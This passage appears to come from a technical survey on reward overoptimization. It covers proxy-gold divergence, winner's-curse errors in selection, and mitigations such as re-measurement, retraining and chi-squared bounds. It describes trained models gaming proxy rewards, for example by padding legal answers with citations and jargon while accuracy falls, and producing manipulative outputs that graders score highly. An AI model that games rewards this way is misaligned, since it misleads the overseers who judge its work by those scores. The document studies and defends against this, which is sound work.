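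Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, based on Qwen3, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the tested values of n.

This peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the fit explained 99 percent of the variation. The relationship remained when added noise changed about a third of the labels. More data therefore raises the peak slowly, because √(log M) rises by only 40 percent as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

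Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit for normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL divergence, the gain in true value can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization can't raise this limit, because the preference data contain too little information about which answers are best. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM).

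Proxy and gold scores can also diverge when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rubric rewards and tested them on a different set of tasks. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score continued to rise to 72 percent. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The change of tasks may have contributed to both declines.

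In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), performance fell below its starting level, which is the more serious kind of fall. Reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward but lowered accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, so the developers could have detected the problem from a modest number of labels.

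The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45, although accuracy on a smaller test set had dropped from 50 to 33 percent since step 15. If 0.007 were the divergence between distributions of whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most 6 percentage points, so the logged figure was probably an average per token. A developer who sets a KL limit needs to know whether the software reports the divergence per token or per answer.

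*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified conditions under which optimizing against a flawed reward model produces steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as a rise followed by a fall. A developer therefore can't assume that some early optimization is always safe.

### Accurate predictions that fail where it matters

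A model can predict past data almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about the option it ranks highest. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A decision maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The past data are unlimited, free of noise and spread evenly across all levels.

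The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak outcome is 1, the least-squares line has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2, so it predicts the best outcome at t = 1. With t₀ = 0.99, the prediction there is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Yet the average squared error over the past data is only 0.0033, and the average absolute error is about 0.012. Nearly all the large errors are in the last 1 percent of the range, which is where the decision maker chooses.

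Splitting the sample doesn't help, because a line fitted to a second set of data would be the same. This error comes from a model that is too simple, unlike the familiar optimizer's curse, which comes from noise that differs between samples. Bastani and colleagues describe a second example in which the model is flexible enough but regularization causes the overstatement.

They call the fitted line well calibrated because its error is small on average. Its highest predictions are far too high, so it isn't calibrated in the stricter sense of E[V | U] = U. A plot of average outcomes by score band would show the drop if the top band were narrow enough. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on average calibration error, but it doesn't show that a score calibrated at every level would fail under selection.

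Bastani and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities, using a model that predicts each person's chance of employment in each city. Choosing the city with the highest prediction is like best-of-n, with the person as the prompt and the cities as the responses. They built the artificial data so that no assignment could beat random assignment, but the standard evaluation method still gave an estimated employment gain of about 60 percent. Published estimates of the gain for real refugee data range from 22 to 75 percent.

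These results don't show that the real gains are zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. Such estimates use past cases in which a random assignment matched what the new policy would choose, and weight them based on how likely that match was. Researchers rarely use such estimates. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that the survey found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model that had made the decisions.

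### Proxies that fail in a new domain

A more basic objection to modelling error as independent noise is that proxies usually fail because circumstances change. A smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but it would indicate very little in a world with far more artificial faces than people. An expert normally judges a research proposal well, but may not if it contains manipulation too skilful to notice. Such errors could be almost absent from the reference outputs but common after optimization.

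The researchers who proposed the independent model agreed that independence is a strong assumption and that failures of this other kind are probably more important overall. They said earlier work had already shown how optimizing one goal can damage another, and they wanted to show that optimization can fail even when error and value are independent. They also found no simple form of dependence to assume instead, although they expected similar results under weaker assumptions.

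A simple mixture shows how the objection applies to a developer who has tested a score. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard normal scores with Berkson error, but one output in 100,000 is manipulative, with a score of 5 and a true value of 0. A test on 1,000 random outputs would almost certainly include no manipulative ones. Outputs that score above 3 have an average true value of about 3.3, as Berkson error predicts. Above 4, about a quarter of outputs are manipulative, and the average is 3.2. Above 4.5, three quarters are manipulative, and the average is 1.2.

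Selecting outputs by score reveals a problem that was already in the reference pool. Reinforcement learning could make this problem much worse by teaching the model to produce manipulative outputs every time. If the reference model never produced such outputs, no test of its outputs could have found the problem.

### Measuring again after optimization

The most direct check is to repeat the regression of true value on score with outputs from the optimized model. If the relationship was linear and training acted only through the score, the slope should be unchanged. A developer should also compare optimized and reference outputs that have the same score. If the optimized ones have lower gold scores, training has led the model to produce new outputs or to favour the worse ones at that score.

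Measuring the slope takes more data after selection, because the selected outputs have similar scores. The standard deviation of best-of-100 winners' scores is only about 0.43 times the original, so the developer needs more than five times as many outputs for the same precision. Measuring the disappointment takes only about 200 outputs, as it did for a top score band.

Gui and colleagues recommend using their test of the highest scores as an audit before deployment, with independent ground truth. They warn that the test could also help someone optimize against a weak reward model.

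Some measures of a grader's accuracy get worse simply because the language model has improved. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied graders that check only one requirement of a task. In their mathematics experiment, an answer succeeded if it was correct and had the right format. Training raised the share of answers with the right format from 42 to 98 percent. They measured how often the format grader scored a random successful answer above a random failed one, counting ties as half. This figure fell from 92 to 51 percent.

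The grader still recognized bad formatting about as well as before. Almost all the remaining failures had the right format and a wrong answer, and a format grader can't distinguish those from successes. If q is the share of failures that meet the grader's requirement, even a grader that checks the requirement perfectly scores only 1 − q/2 on this measure. A developer should therefore test such a grader on outputs that fail the requirement it checks.

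### Retraining on new outputs

If the relationship between score and true value has changed, the developer can collect new labels on the optimized outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd · log k more than with a single reward model. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it makes the highest achievable gold score k times as high, so it can't hold for many rounds. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeated retraining does slow overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

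Retraining also doesn't remove the disappointment caused by classical noise. In the formula, this effect is part of α, which doesn't change with the number of rounds.

Retraining a reward model only on new outputs can damage it. Once a language model has stopped making a mistake, its new outputs contain few examples of it, and a reward model trained on them may no longer recognize it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with a grader for electrocardiogram tasks. Retraining it on new outputs, with overall success as the label, made it worse at detecting violations in outputs from other models. When they kept old failures in the training data, this didn't happen. Correct labels alone wouldn't have been enough, because the new data contained too few failures.

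### Limiting how far the model moves

A developer can also limit how far optimization moves the output distribution. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its correlation r with true reward under the reference policy, where r must be positive. They say that reward hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy makes true reward lower than it was under that policy. Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

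χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π₀[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²].

Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average score and average true value since the start, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy. The bound is

ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π₀))).

The bound follows from writing the standardized score as r times the standardized true value plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder e. Under the reference policy, e has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with true value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from ΔU and dividing by r gives the bound.

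The bound requires both variances to be finite and the new policy to produce no outputs that were impossible under the old one. It doesn't require independence, calibration or light tails, and it holds even when training favours the worst outputs at each score. The penalty in the bound is larger when the correlation r is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

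Because the bound covers the worst case, it guarantees much less than selection usually achieves. For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.707, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.32 standard deviations for n = 4, while either normal error model gives 0.73. For n = 16, it guarantees no gain. With a correlation of 0.9, it guarantees a gain of 0.66 for n = 16 but none for n = 100.

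Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of extreme scores from one in a trillion to one in a thousand produced a KL divergence of only 0.02, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the bound applies to the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on changes in occupancy in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In all four, it gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty on changes in the agent's choice of actions, and chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence.

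A bound this strict can prevent the model from learning a useful new ability if that ability requires outputs that the reference model almost never produces. The bound therefore suits modest improvements to a model that is already capable. After each round of optimization, the developer can measure r again on the new model's outputs and use that model as the reference for the next round.
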